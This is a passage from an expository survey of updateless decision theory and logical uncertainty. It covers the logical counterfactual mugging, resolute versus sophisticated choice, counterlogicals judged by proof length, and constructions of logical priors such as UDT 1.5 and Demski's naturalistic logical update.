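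Garrabrant's advice, as Demski recalled it, was that the agent should not assign a probability to being the copy, and should act on a policy it would have endorsed in advance. If the agent instead gives probability q to being the copy, the expected value of paying is 10,000q − 100(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 1/101, or just under 1%. An agent confident enough in its arithmetic to put q below that would still refuse.

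Demski compared the situation to the problem of the *absent-minded driver*, who wants to leave a road at the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether he has passed the first. The first exit is worth 0, the second 4, and driving past both 1. If he plans the trip at home, his best policy is to drive on with probability 2/3 at any exit he reaches. When he reaches one, he should be 3/5 confident that it is the first, and if he uses that number to recalculate in the most obvious way, the best probability of driving on comes out as 1/3. He would abandon his plan without having learned anything unexpected.

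Demski wondered how much the argument depends on how Omega does its computation. It seems to depend a good deal. If Omega studies the agent's code and proves what it would do, without running it, there may be no copy that the agent could be. In Dai's bargaining problem nobody has to simulate anybody, so the paperclip agent would need some other reason to give up its universe.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

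Philosophers studied conflicts between earlier and later selves long before anyone posed such conflicts using digits of pi. They distinguish three kinds of chooser. A *naive* chooser adopts whichever plan looks best at the time, without asking whether it will carry the plan out. A *sophisticated* chooser reasons backwards from the end, predicting what it will prefer at each later step, and picks the best plan that it would actually follow. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and then sticks to the plan because it adopted it. The main defence of resolute choice is Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). David Gauthier defended a similar position, that a procedure for choosing is rational only if it leads to successful choices.

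Suppose each of them learns the rules of the logical mugging in advance, will compute the digit before Omega asks, and has no contract to sign.

| Chooser | Plan before computing the digit | Response when Omega asks | Value of the game at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pay | Refuses | $0 |
| Sophisticated | Refuse | Refuses | $0 |
| Resolute | Pay | Pays | $4,950 |

An agent that plans to pay Omega and then refuses is naive, and a dealer who knows no more about pi than the agent does can take its money. The dealer sells it a contract that binds it to pay, for $1,000, which looks cheap to an agent that values the commitment at $4,950. If the digit is zero, the dealer offers to tear up the contract for $50. The agent would otherwise have to pay Omega $100, so it accepts the offer and refuses Omega. If the digit is one, Omega works out that the agent would have bought its way out of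 the contract on a zero, and withholds the prize. The agent loses $1,050 in the first case and $1,000 in the second, and would have lost nothing if it had avoided the dealer.

This is a *diachronic Dutch book*, a series of deals at different times that together guarantee a loss. It doesn't work on a sophisticated chooser, which would foresee the second offer and buy the contract only if nobody could cancel it. A sophisticated chooser also never breaks a plan, because it never planned to pay. Philosophers who define dynamic inconsistency as failing to carry out one's plans therefore regard it as consistent, although it refuses to pay and ends up with nothing. So a ban on broken plans is not enough to show that rationality requires paying.

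Dai replied by asking what a sophisticated chooser would do if it could change its own decision procedure. Before hearing how Omega's coin had landed, it would turn itself into an agent that pays. In that sense it fails to endorse itself. Dai preferred this test to asking whether the agent "wants to commit", because a sophisticated chooser may regard commitment as futile and so arguably not want it. His example was the ordinary coin, but a sophisticated chooser that has not yet computed the digit would make the same change. It is therefore temporally inconsistent in the sense used here, even though its plans and actions always match.

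A resolute chooser has the opposite difficulty of explaining why it should keep to a plan it no longer likes. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen answers that the later self has an incentive to respect the earlier self's resolve when resolute choice is best for the two of them. This is plausible for someone who sticks to a savings plan and is later glad to have the money. It is less helpful with Omega, because the self that pays gets nothing, then or later, and the self that would have collected the $10,000 belongs to a world that the proof has ruled out. McClennen's agent must also have made a resolution, but in Nesov's original story it has had no chance to make one, because it first hears of the game when Omega asks for the money.

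### Is it a fault to need a binding contract?

Some philosophers see nothing wrong with an agent that would profit from binding itself but can't. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne took this view in 2004. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) quotes their conclusion that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind".

The best-known case from Arntzenius and colleagues is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve at shorter and shorter intervals, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Whatever she does about the others, taking one more piece never changes whether the total number is finite or infinite, so she accepts every piece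 and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the hundredth piece, she would have nearly all of the apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and colleagues blame her inability to bind herself and leave standard decision theory as it is. An agent that refuses Omega could defend itself by blaming the same inability.

Meacham thinks this defence changes the subject. To say that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself is to say that she would be fine in a different situation, and we wanted to know what she should do in this one. He allows that a theory is not at fault for a bad result that *no* theory could avoid without binding. But some theories do avoid it. His example is *cohesive decision theory*, which he built for the purpose. It considers comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem an agent might face, and values a strategy s at

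Σ c₀(w : s) × u₀(w),

summing over possible worlds w. Here u₀ is the agent's initial utility function, and c₀(w : s) is the initial probability of w on the supposition that the agent follows s. The agent then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for the problem in front of it. No willpower or earlier resolution is necessary. This is very close to UDT 1.1, although Meacham came to it from a different literature.

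A more radical defence is to deny that an agent's earlier and later selves have any duty to agree. David Christensen used this idea in 1991 against the standard Dutch book argument for updating on evidence. If we think of the person who makes each bet as a separate self, the selves' combined loss shows no more about the rationality of any of them than it would for a group of strangers. The same could be said of the agent that bought and then cancelled the dealer's contract, since it had good reasons for each deal given what it knew at the time.

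### Decision theories that recommend themselves

One way to answer Christensen is to look for a fault that exists at a single moment. Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision, so one can apply a theory to the question of whether to adopt it. A theory is *self-recommending* if, by its own standard, adopting it is among the best options, and *self-undermining* if not. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct. If one were, it would be right about which options are permissible, including its verdict that using it is impermissible. But it can hardly be irrational to use the correct theory of rationality.

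Pettigrew prefers this test to Dutch books partly because a Dutch book shows only that a theory does badly in one particular series of decisions. The theory might do well enough elsewhere to make up for this. Likewise, before an agent gives up a theory because of the mugging, it has to weigh how likely it is to meet Omega against everything else it uses the theory for.

Failing the test is more telling than passing it, since a theory that permits everything passes trivially. Pettigrew finds that Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility theory*, which allows for an agent's attitude to risk, undermines itself, while ordinary expected utility theory passes. But the version that passes assumes that the agent's choice is independent of the state of the world. This assumption fails in the case of Omega, because whether Omega pays out depends on how the agent chooses.

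When a predictor is involved, however, evidential decision theory can fail to recommend itself. Meacham describes two transparent boxes. The first always contains $1,000, and the second contains $1,000,000 if a nearly perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. An agent that follows evidential decision theory takes both boxes whatever it sees, so it usually finds only the $1,000. Before the agent sees the boxes, though, the theory strongly favors a rule of taking only the second box, even when it is visibly empty. Causal decision theory likewise fails to recommend itself in Satan's Apple. But Meacham holds that both theories do recommend themselves if the agents can bind themselves. Someone who agrees with Arntzenius and colleagues that binding excuses a theory will therefore not be persuaded by this test either.

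An agent that refuses to pay on a digit of pi appears to fail in the same way, since while it is ignorant of the digit it would rather follow a theory that pays. But it has an excuse that it would lack if Omega tossed a coin. Meacham does not count it against a theory if an agent wants to replace the theory only because it expects its later beliefs to be faulty. For example, someone who knows that a coin landed heads, and expects to forget this, has reason to adopt the rule "always bet on heads". In the logical mugging, the earlier beliefs fall short instead. A probability of 1/2 for a digit of pi was reasonable only because the agent had not finished thinking, whereas no amount of thought would have improved a probability of 1/2 for a fair coin. The agent can therefore say that its earlier self wanted a different theory out of ignorance of arithmetic, and that this is no reason to distrust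 the theory it has.

Pettigrew allows for a similar excuse, that it might be wrong to use a correct theory if it were so demanding that the agent could never work out its verdicts. He sets this aside by assuming that the agent always manages to pick an option the theory permits. An agent that cannot yet compute a digit of pi may not satisfy that assumption.

Cohesive decision theory also treats coins and digits differently. Critics have asked Meacham why an agent should go by its initial credences when it has better ones. He answers that this begs the question if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by one's current credences, and that a decision rule is justified by giving intuitively correct verdicts. That defence is weaker when the verdict is to pay because 2 + 2 = 4, which Slepnev himself found hard to accept. Meacham's preferred reading of "initial" is also awkward for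 the logical case, because he suggests using the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence at all. By the usual laws of probability, a reasoner with no evidence is still certain of every mathematical truth, including the millionth digit of pi. With those credences, cohesive decision theory pays Omega when the outcome depends on a real coin and refuses when it depends on a digit. It pays in both cases only if it starts from the credences of a reasoner who is still ignorant of some mathematics.

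## Is there a fact about what the agent would do if a theorem were false?

When the digit is one, Omega must work out what the agent would have done on a zero before deciding whether to reward it. If the problem used a coin, Omega could run the agent's program on the input "tails", but when a digit of pi is in fact one, no correct calculation gives a zero. If there is no fact about what the agent would have done, the early agent's expected value of $4,950 for the policy of paying is not well defined either, and it is hard to say what the later agent does wrong by refusing.

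### Surgery on the agent's program

Nesov's answer in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* was that Omega can edit the agent's program. His illustration uses the 10,001st decimal digit of pi, which is 5, in a game where Omega asks for money on an even digit and gives the reward on an odd one. The agent has a procedure Pi(n) that calculates the nth digit, and its whole strategy is one line:

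`if (Is_Odd(Pi(n))) then Give("$100")`

This agent would refuse in the only case where Omega asks. But if Omega simply runs the program on the 10,001st digit, the output is "$100", because the digit is odd, and Omega would wrongly reward the agent. So Nesov's Omega first replaces the expression Is_Odd(Pi(n)) with the value it would have for an even digit, and runs the rest:

`if (false) then Give("$100")`

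This program gives nothing, and Omega keeps the $10,000.

One reader asked what Omega would do with an agent programmed to pay if a contradiction is provable, since a false digit contradicts arithmetic and might therefore make the agent pay. The reply was that the surgery replaces Pi(10,000) with 7 in the program without changing what Pi(10,000) evaluates to, so the result is a valid program with no contradiction in it. This turns a question about impossible mathematics into one about what a slightly different program does. That question has an answer, but the answer may not tell us what the *original* agent would have done.

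Omega can treat the coin in the same way, by writing "tails" where the program reads the coin. The place to make the change is obvious because the coin's outcome enters the program at one point. It is also obvious if Omega picks the index n at random, since Omega can then run the agent on the 10,000th digit, which really is even, instead of the 10,001st. But when the index is fixed, Omega has to find the part of the program that represents the digit's parity, and Nesov acknowledged that this part might be buried in obfuscated machine code. He thought the meaning of the problem would identify it because, he argued, an agent considering what it will do on an even digit is talking about that part of its own program. His argument describes the part Omega needs but does not include a method of finding it.

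Wei Dai pressed the point by asking whether an agent that should pay because the 10,000th digit of pi is even should also pay because 0 is even, and how Omega would work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd. Nesov replied that the second counterfactual is harder to construct because so much of the agent's other knowledge depends on 0 being even, whereas a distant digit of pi is nearly independent of everything else the agent knows. He thought the difference was one of degree and expected the idea to extend to the hard cases.

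Dai concluded that there is no objective answer in either case, and that what Omega computes depends on the details of Omega's own code. Suppose one Omega looks for a procedure that calculates pi and another looks for stored digits. The second Omega's surgery will alter an agent that reads its digits from a table, but the first's will not. If an agent knew which Omega it would meet and stood to gain enough, it would rewrite itself so that this Omega's surgery gave the profitable result. For any program, some possible Omega's surgery would make a rewrite worthwhile. Dai argued that if all these problems count as tests of reflective consistency, then no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent.

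Dai's argument allows Omega's surgery to be arbitrary. A strange enough Omega could misread even an agent that pays regardless of the digit. One could reply that only sensible surgeries should count, but one would then have to say which ones are sensible.

### What happens to the agent's own calculation

Much of the disagreement about whether to pay comes from different assumptions about how Omega makes its prediction. There are three possibilities:

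- **Announced digit.** Omega tells the agent that the digit is zero, and the agent doesn't check. If the digit is really one, Omega can find out what the agent would have done by giving a copy the same message. Dai agreed that this version has an objective answer, which Omega gets by running the agent's code on that input.
- **Altered calculation.** The agent calculates the digit for itself. If the digit is really one, Omega changes the calculation in the copy so that it comes out as zero. This is Nesov's surgery.
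- **Untouched calculation.** The agent calculates the digit for itself, and Omega lets the copy do the same. If the digit is really one, the copy hears Omega ask for money, does the sum, and gets one.

Dai argued in 2009 that when the calculation is untouched, the agent should trust its own result, because it then wins whatever the digit is. Nesov replied that Omega wants to know what the agent would do if the digit were zero, not what a copy would do after finding a one, and his post grew out of that reply. The two were discussing games with different payoffs. Here Omega asks for money if the digit is zero, and the agent initially considers zero and one equally likely.

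| Response when asked | Digit is zero | Digit is one, calculation altered | Digit is one, calculation untouched | Average if altered | Average if untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if its own calculation gives one | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

Omega asks for money only on a zero, so an agent that is asked and then calculates a one must be the copy. Paying costs a copy nothing, which is why the odd-looking policy in the last row can work. If Omega leaves the copy's calculation alone, this policy keeps the $100 on a zero and collects the $10,000 on a one. It is worth $5,000, the same as a bet on the digit that the agent can decline after calculating it. If Omega alters the copy's calculation, the copy never sees a one and doesn't pay, so the policy is worth nothing.

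A UDT agent that uses its latest theorems automatically follows the policy in the last row. It still refuses after proving a zero, but after proving a one it assigns a value of $10,000 to paying when asked, so it pays. Its earlier self wants the same policy when the calculation is unaltered, so the two selves agree. They also agree when Omega only announces the digit, since the agent then pays as planned. They disagree only when the calculation is altered, so Demski's argument that such an agent is temporally inconsistent needs a predictor that alters the calculation, or another arrangement with the same effect.

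Dai also suggested a reason for an agent to pay a predictor that alters calculations, one that doesn't require the agent to imagine false mathematics. When the agent's procedure returns a zero, the digit may be zero, or it may be one and someone has modified the agent's code. The agent cannot tell which, so it should act as if it did not know the digit. On this reading, the agent is unsure which program it is, which is an empirical question, and it can still believe that a mathematical truth could not have been otherwise. Garrabrant's argument about a deceived simulation relies on the same uncertainty.

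### Weighing counterlogicals by length of proof

In a comment on Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, jacobt objected that the mugging is not well defined if the agent checks the digit. If the digit is odd, the mugging depends on what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, which is impossible because a sound check would have shown that it was odd. Omega could instead ask what the agent would do if its checking procedure malfunctioned, but jacobt noted that the problem would then be about doubting one's own mental faculties.

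One reply was that Omega could compare the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" is a theorem, but so is "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". Calculating the digit is enough to prove both, because it shows that the "if" part is false, and a falsehood implies everything. But one theorem may have a shorter proof than the other. If the agent's program simply says to pay when asked, a few lines prove the first theorem, while the second may require the whole calculation of the digit. Omega should then go by the shorter proof and conclude that the agent would pay. Updateless theorists had already used the same rule for agents that reason about actions they will not take.

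The rule cannot give two answers as long as the digit is hard to calculate. If both theorems had short proofs, one could combine them into a short proof that the digit is not even, because the agent cannot both pay and refuse. The supposition that the digit is even automatically applies to every procedure that can easily be proved to calculate the digit, whether inside or outside the agent, so Omega does not have to search the program for the right place to cut.

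A reader objected that when a digit is easy to calculate, there might be a very short proof of its true parity, and the agent might have no way to arrange a still shorter proof that it would pay. Omega might then find that the proof of refusing is the shorter one, and it is hard to see why the agent should lose the reward for that. One response was that a logical coin is only supposed to work when it is harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. An agent that already knows a statement is false has no reason to make commitments in case it is true, so perhaps it should not pay in such cases anyway. This limit is sensible, but it excludes many cases, because a proof of what a complicated agent will do could be longer than the calculation of the digit.

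Proof length also depends on which axioms a reasoner starts with. Once a reasoner takes a theorem as an axiom, the theorem's own proof no longer adds to the length of proofs that use it. One participant pointed out that agents that know different theorems could therefore disagree about which counterlogicals are true.

A more serious problem is that the shortest proof can run in the wrong direction. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which answers a conjecture by Garrabrant, describes an agent with two actions. Action 2 earns 5. Action 1 earns 10 if Peano arithmetic (PA, the standard axioms for the whole numbers) is consistent, and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 leads to 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is presumably consistent, one would expect that action 1 would earn 10. Yet PA proves that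 if the agent takes action 1, it earns 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and does not earn 0. Then PA is consistent, because otherwise the payoff would be 0.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 leads to 10. PA can confirm that this proof exists, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1, and hence that it earns 10.
3. Since PA is consistent and proves all this, it cannot refute the supposition in step 1. So PA with that supposition added is consistent too.
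4. PA with the supposition added has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do so. PA therefore refutes the supposition, which means that taking action 1 implies earning 0.

If the agent searches only for proofs up to a certain length, this argument still works, and its length grows only with the logarithm of the limit. Any proof that action 1 leads to 10 must be longer than the limit, since the agent would otherwise find it and take action 1. The shorter-proof rule therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have earned 0 and arithmetic would have been inconsistent. The error is in step 2, which reasons backwards from the agent's action to its cause, a successful search. Accounts of causal reasoning prevent this by cutting the links between an event and its causes before deriving the event's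 consequences. The write-up of the counterexample concludes that logic has no good equivalent yet.

This example concerns an action, and reasoning about a digit of pi need not be as circular. It still shows that proof length does not work as a general definition of what would follow from a false statement.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from a 2013 meeting of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a definition based on consistency instead. It gives each theory a "quality", which is 1 if the theory is consistent. A statement A would then counterfactually imply B if "A and B" had the same quality as A alone. The problem is that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent both with the claim that PA is consistent and with the claim that it is not, so it would counterfactually imply both.

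Functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, has the same gap. It asks what would happen if the agent's decision procedure gave a different output. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full statement of the theory needs "a non-trivial theory of logical counterfactuals", although the classic problems can be discussed without one. *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that the theory's proponents, Yudkowsky and Soares, do not explain how to calculate probabilities on a mathematically false supposition, and asks why they need such a supposition. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses differently. Such agents are possible, so this supposition is not mathematically false. That may work for actions, but it does not help Omega, because pi could not have been different.

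*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes erasing some of the agent's information and asking what would follow from the information that remains. In the mugging, Omega would have to erase the digit and everything the agent could use to work it out again.

### How many places is pi hidden in?

Erasing that much may be impossible for a universal inductor, the kind of sequence predictor that updateless theorists had hoped to use. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an agent that uses such an inductor to pick its policy before it has seen any theorems. The inductor favours sequences that short programs can generate. A short program generates all the digits of pi, while a sequence that follows pi for a long way and then departs from it usually takes a longer one. Once the inductor has seen enough of pi, it therefore expects the rest, whether or not it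 has seen any theorems of arithmetic. It was meant to be unsure of a distant digit because it did not yet know which axioms were true, but it is unsure only about which theory it is in, and the mugging requires it to be unsure what a computation will output.

In 2018 Diffractor, a pseudonymous contributor to the Alignment Forum, used this to argue that the mugging is unfair. Diffractor imagined an inductor that has seen a long initial stretch of pi and faces a mugging over a much later digit. If it is powerful enough, it already gives the true digit a high probability. It adopts the policy of paying if that digit brings the reward, because it is confident that Omega will never really ask, and refuses otherwise. These are the choices in the last row of the table, and they are the best available if Omega does not alter the calculation. A reader objected that the mugging was meant to use a digit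 the agent cannot work out in advance, and that no inductor can predict a digit too distant to compute efficiently. That seems right for any realistic inductor, but the rest of Diffractor's argument is about what happens when Omega tries to alter the calculation.

To make the inductor believe a false digit of pi, Omega has to alter every part of it that contains information about pi. Like a logical inductor, it combines the views of all efficient traders. Some of these traders calculate pi by well-known methods, and others by methods that nobody has invented yet. Some work on encrypted data, so the digits never appear in readable form. Some estimate pi by random sampling, and some check their own calculations and report an error if anyone has tampered with them. One group might even push the price of an obscure sentence to a value that encodes digits of pi, for another trader to read. If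 Omega changes the digit in one place, it also has to change everything that depends on it, and so on until it has falsified all of mathematics. Diffractor compares this to asking what an algorithm that relies on a basic matrix operation would output if that operation did not exist.

Omega could alter only the calculations it can recognise. Diffractor then considers two inductors in a game where the digit is really one. Most of the influence in inductor A belongs to traders whose calculations of pi are too well disguised for Omega to find, while most of the influence in inductor B belongs to traders that Omega can alter. After Omega's alterations, A still believes the digit is one and pays, while B believes it is zero and refuses. So A gets the reward and B gets nothing, although both know the true digit and use it in the same way. Omega is rewarding how an agent thinks, much like an environment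 that rewards programs for being written in Python.

Diffractor adds that Omega is in effect tampering with the agent's prior. Suppose someone decides how to treat you by simulating what you would do if you were convinced that the moon was about to hit the earth. You probably can't control what that version of you does, and it seems unreasonable to judge your decision theory by its behavior. An agent that knew how Omega would alter its beliefs could rewrite itself to pay whenever it noticed signs that Omega had done so, but this would work only if Omega examined the agent after the rewrite.

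Inductors A and B fare differently only because each bases its decision to pay on the digit, so always paying when asked seems to avoid the unfairness. Omega's surgery would then make no difference to either inductor, and both would get the reward. In the table, too, an agent that always pays averages $4,950 whether or not Omega alters the calculation. This policy is safer than relying on one's own result when one doesn't know what Omega will do. But an inductor that already knows the digit is zero has no reason to adopt it. It would need a prior that leaves the digit uncertain, and a powerful universal inductor doesn't supply one.

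If Diffractor is right, logical updatelessness loses much of its original rationale. Slepnev asked whether an agent must keep caring about worlds where a mathematical truth is false. Diffractor answers that such worlds play no part in the problem, and that an agent has reason to pay only when its answer affects a computation that the predictor actually carries out. On this view, refusing to pay an Omega that uses an arbitrary method of surgery does not show a defect in the agent's decision theory, and the agent can freely use any mathematics that the predictor's computation leaves unchanged.

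### Predictors that do not know the digit

Omega needs surgery only because it knows the digit and has to suppose something it knows to be false. A reader of Diffractor's post removed the need for surgery by limiting what Omega knows. The reader's version uses the 10¹⁰th digit of pi and assumes that nobody can learn anything about its parity in 10⁵ steps of computation, but anybody can calculate it in 10¹⁰⁰. At first everyone, including Omega, has only 10⁵ steps. Omega estimates the probability p that the agent will later pay $1 if the digit is odd. Then everyone gets 10¹⁰⁰ steps. If the digit is even, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability p, and if it is odd, the agent may pay Omega $1.

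Omega's estimate is an ordinary conditional probability, made before Omega knows the parity. No one has to edit a program or deceive a copy. If Omega is good at predicting the agent, a policy of paying is worth about ½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50 at the outset, and refusing is worth about nothing. Paying is the better policy as long as it raises p by more than ten percentage points, so Omega doesn't have to be very accurate.

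The agent's earlier and later selves fully disagree again. When the agent decides, it has already calculated that the digit is odd and Omega has already fixed p, so paying costs $1 and gains it nothing. An agent that acts on its latest theorems will refuse, and Omega will have foreseen this and set p close to 0. Relying on its own result no longer helps the agent, because it chooses only when the digit is odd, so no copy ever finds that Omega has said something false. Garrabrant's example of an agent guided by a logical inductor has the same structure, with a powerful predictor that does not yet know the bit.

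A similar point applies to a card game in which no one has a special ability to predict. Alice gets a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states how likely he thinks it is that the card is high. Suppose Alice loses the square of that probability, in dollars. When her card is low, she would like to show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 half the time, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows her cards, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. If the cards are dealt by a pseudorandom program that neither of them can predict, which card Alice gets is a mathematical fact. Bob still doesn't have to consider what would happen if that fact were false, because he only has to know her strategy.

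Dai's bargaining problem also survives, because Omega makes no prediction in it, but the winner still has to judge what the loser would have done if it had won.

These examples support a narrower claim than the one that startled Slepnev, because they require someone to act or make an agreement before learning the mathematical fact. Nobody is in that position with 2 + 2 = 4. But by the time the agent has to pay, the fact may be as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4, so to benefit from the early arrangement, it must still act on the probability it assigned before it found a proof.

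## What probabilities could an agent keep for statements it later refutes?

At stakes of $10,000 against $100, an agent that has proved that the digit is zero will pay Omega only if it still gives "the digit is one" a probability above 1/101. It therefore needs a logical prior that gives some false statements a positive probability. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, Slepnev suggests that the agent could inherit this prior from its creators, who lacked the computing power to tell which of those statements were false.

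The simplest idea is to give every sentence a probability of 1/2. Demski rejected it in *Naturalistic Logical Updates* because a usable prior needs more structure. For a decimal digit of pi, the ten sentences "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on would each get 1/2, so the agent would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the digit is 0, and likewise for the other nine digits. It would pay up to $5 for all ten tickets, though exactly one pays out. It also could not choose a policy, because "if the agent pays, it gains $10,000" and "if the agent refuses, it gains $10,000" would be equally probable.

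A prior that obeyed all the laws of probability would have the opposite fault, since it would assign probability 0 to the false value of the digit. The prior therefore has to reflect some logical connections but not others.

### Random theories and random proofs

Slepnev worked on this problem with Paul Christiano and others at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in September 2013. They started from a method that Christiano and Benja Fallenstein had devised for drawing a consistent theory at random. It begins with no axioms and goes through all possible axioms in turn. If the theory so far proves or refutes the next axiom, the method skips it. Otherwise, it adds either the axiom or its negation at random. Every consistent theory with a finite list of axioms has some chance of being drawn. But a consistent theory that includes the axioms of arithmetic already settles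 every digit of pi, so this method cannot leave a digit uncertain.

The group tried weakening the test. They called a theory *locally consistent* if no *short* proof derives a contradiction from it. Arithmetic plus a false statement about the billionth digit of pi can pass this test, because refuting the statement may require a very long proof.

The construction can get stuck. Suppose "short" means under 1,000 lines, and the theory so far contains a contradiction that takes 1,500 lines to derive. Adding the next axiom, A, might allow a contradiction in 800 lines, and adding "not A" might allow one in 700. Both additions then fail the test, although the theory itself passed, so the method cannot continue. The group considered going back to adjust the earlier probabilities, but dropped the idea because they could not guarantee that the probabilities would settle rather than oscillate.

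Their next attempt avoided the problem by starting with complete theories, which already contain every statement or its negation. Each theory gets a "quality" between 0 and 1, which is the chance that it passes a randomly chosen test of local consistency. A statement's quality is that of the highest-quality theory containing it. Under this definition, arithmetic counterfactually implies both that it is consistent and that it is not.

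Sampling proofs instead of theories finally seemed to work. A hypothetical machine writes out random strings of symbols, producing short ones more often than long ones, and discards any that are not valid proofs. Some of the remaining proofs show that if the agent does action a, it gets a particular utility. The probability that a would yield utility u is the share of these proofs in which that utility is u. For each action, the probabilities automatically add up to 1. If the theory proves only true statements, every such proof about the action the agent actually takes gives the utility it actually gets.

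For an action that the agent does not take, some arrows lead to absurd results. Their proofs simulate the agent, show that it does not take the action, and conclude that anything would follow if it did. These proofs are usually longer than those that simply trace the consequences of the action, so they carry less weight. If each additional line halves the chance of a proof, one of 20 lines outweighs one of 30 lines by 1,024 to 1. (The shortest proof can still reason backwards from an action to its cause, as the counterexample to the proof-length rule showed.)

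The method also works in an inconsistent theory. Anything follows from a contradiction, but a proof that uses a false axiom about the billionth digit must usually include a calculation of that digit, which makes the proof very long.

### UDT 1.5

Slepnev turned this into a decision procedure that he called UDT 1.5, in case a higher number turned out to be undeserved. It needs a program U that describes the world and returns a utility, and a list of theories T₁, T₂, … with a weight for each. Some of the theories may be inconsistent. The agent then proceeds as follows:

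1. For each candidate program B, sample random proofs from the theories, choosing each theory as often as its weight requires.
2. Keep the proofs of statements of the form "if the agent runs B, then U returns u", and use the share for each value of u as its probability.
3. Look for the program B with the highest expected utility.
4. Run B on whatever the agent has observed, and return B's output.

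The agent searches for a program to run, not for an action, an idea that Slepnev took from Wei Dai. Two games show why this matters. In both, we assume that the agent gives equal weight to two theories, arithmetic with the axiom "the millionth binary digit of pi is zero" and arithmetic with the axiom "it is one", and that the relevant proofs are equally easy to find in each theory. The first game is a straight bet that wins $10,000 on a one and loses $100 on a zero. The second is the mugging, in which Omega alters the copy's calculation so that the copy always gets a zero.

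| Program | Straight bet | Mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the bet, or pay Omega | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Decline the bet, or refuse Omega | $0 | $0 |
| Calculate the digit, and accept or pay only if it is one | $5,000 | $0 |

If the agent could choose only between actions, it would accept the straight bet blind, for $4,950. Because it can choose a program, it picks the one that calculates the digit. It can evaluate this program without doing the calculation, because each theory has an axiom about the digit. Running the program then gives the true digit, so the agent bets correctly.

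In the mugging, the best program pays without calculating anything. The agent may already have a proof that the digit is zero, but finding the proof did not change the weights of the theories, so it still pays. The world-program U has to specify how Omega makes its prediction, and UDT 1.5 doesn't help with that. If Omega did not interfere with the copy's calculation, the program in the last row would be worth $5,000 in the mugging too, and the agent would choose it.

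Slepnev claims these results only for "a suitable prior" and does not say which theories should be on the list or how much weight each should have. The choice matters, because the agent would refuse if every theory on the list had the axiom "the digit is zero".

### A prior that endorses later proofs

Demski was not convinced that the workshop's prior had the properties he wanted. An agent that never revises its prior should still benefit from its own proofs in ordinary problems, where nothing in an impossible world depends on what it does. The best policy under its ignorant prior should therefore be to act on a theorem once the agent has proved it. Demski tried to build this property into the prior through what he called a *naturalistic logical update*.

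Write □φ for "φ is provable", meaning provable in Peano arithmetic. Suppose φ is a theorem that the agent has not yet proved, to which its prior P gives a probability of 0.6. The agent may also consider how likely φ is *if it is provable*, and one would hope for the answer

P(φ | □φ) = 1.

Demski's full definition covers any finite set of sentences of which exactly one is true, such as "the digit is zero" and "the digit is one". He calls this a *partition of truth*. Let C be the claim that φ₁, …, φₖ form one. The prior has a naturalistic logical update if, whenever C is a theorem,

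P(φ₁ | □C) + … + P(φₖ | □C) = 1.

The agent can then improve its beliefs by conditioning on a theorem being provable. Its earlier self has no objection, because it already held these conditional probabilities. This rules out the departures from earlier conditional probabilities that Demski had complained about. In an isolated problem, the best policy under the ignorant prior is to act on the improved beliefs. In the mugging, the other value of the digit keeps its original probability under the prior, so the agent pays.

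Demski proved that a computable prior with this property exists. The construction builds random theories one sentence at a time, much as Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, had done before. It works as follows:

1. Choose a probability distribution μ that gives every sentence some chance of being drawn.
2. Draw sentences from μ again and again. Accept each one that is consistent with those accepted so far, and reject the others.
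3. Let P(φ) be the probability that φ is eventually accepted.

No program can test for consistency with arithmetic in general, so the second step of Demski's method tests for consistency in a much weaker logic called GLS, which a computer can always decide. GLS has rules for "and", "or", "not" and "it is provable that", but it does not analyze the rest of a sentence. A random theory can therefore contain a false statement about a digit of pi, or even the claim that the false statement is provable.

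Unlike the first construction at the workshop, this one can always add either φ or "not φ" to the sentences already accepted. If GLS rejected both, the accepted sentences would have been inconsistent, and the procedure would have rejected one of them earlier. To estimate P(φ), a computer follows the possible sequences of draws until those that have produced φ or its negation account for nearly all the probability.

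GLS also determines how the agent updates when it learns that φ is provable. It includes the principle that whatever is provable is true, so a theory that contains □φ can never accept "not φ" and must eventually accept φ. This gives P(φ | □φ) = 1. The more usual provability logic, GL, covers what arithmetic can prove about its own proofs, and arithmetic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. In GL, "φ is provable" is compatible with "φ is false", so learning that a proof exists might leave φ in doubt. An agent that sampled theories obeying GL's rules would also come to believe that every statement is either provable or refutable, which Gödel showed to be false.

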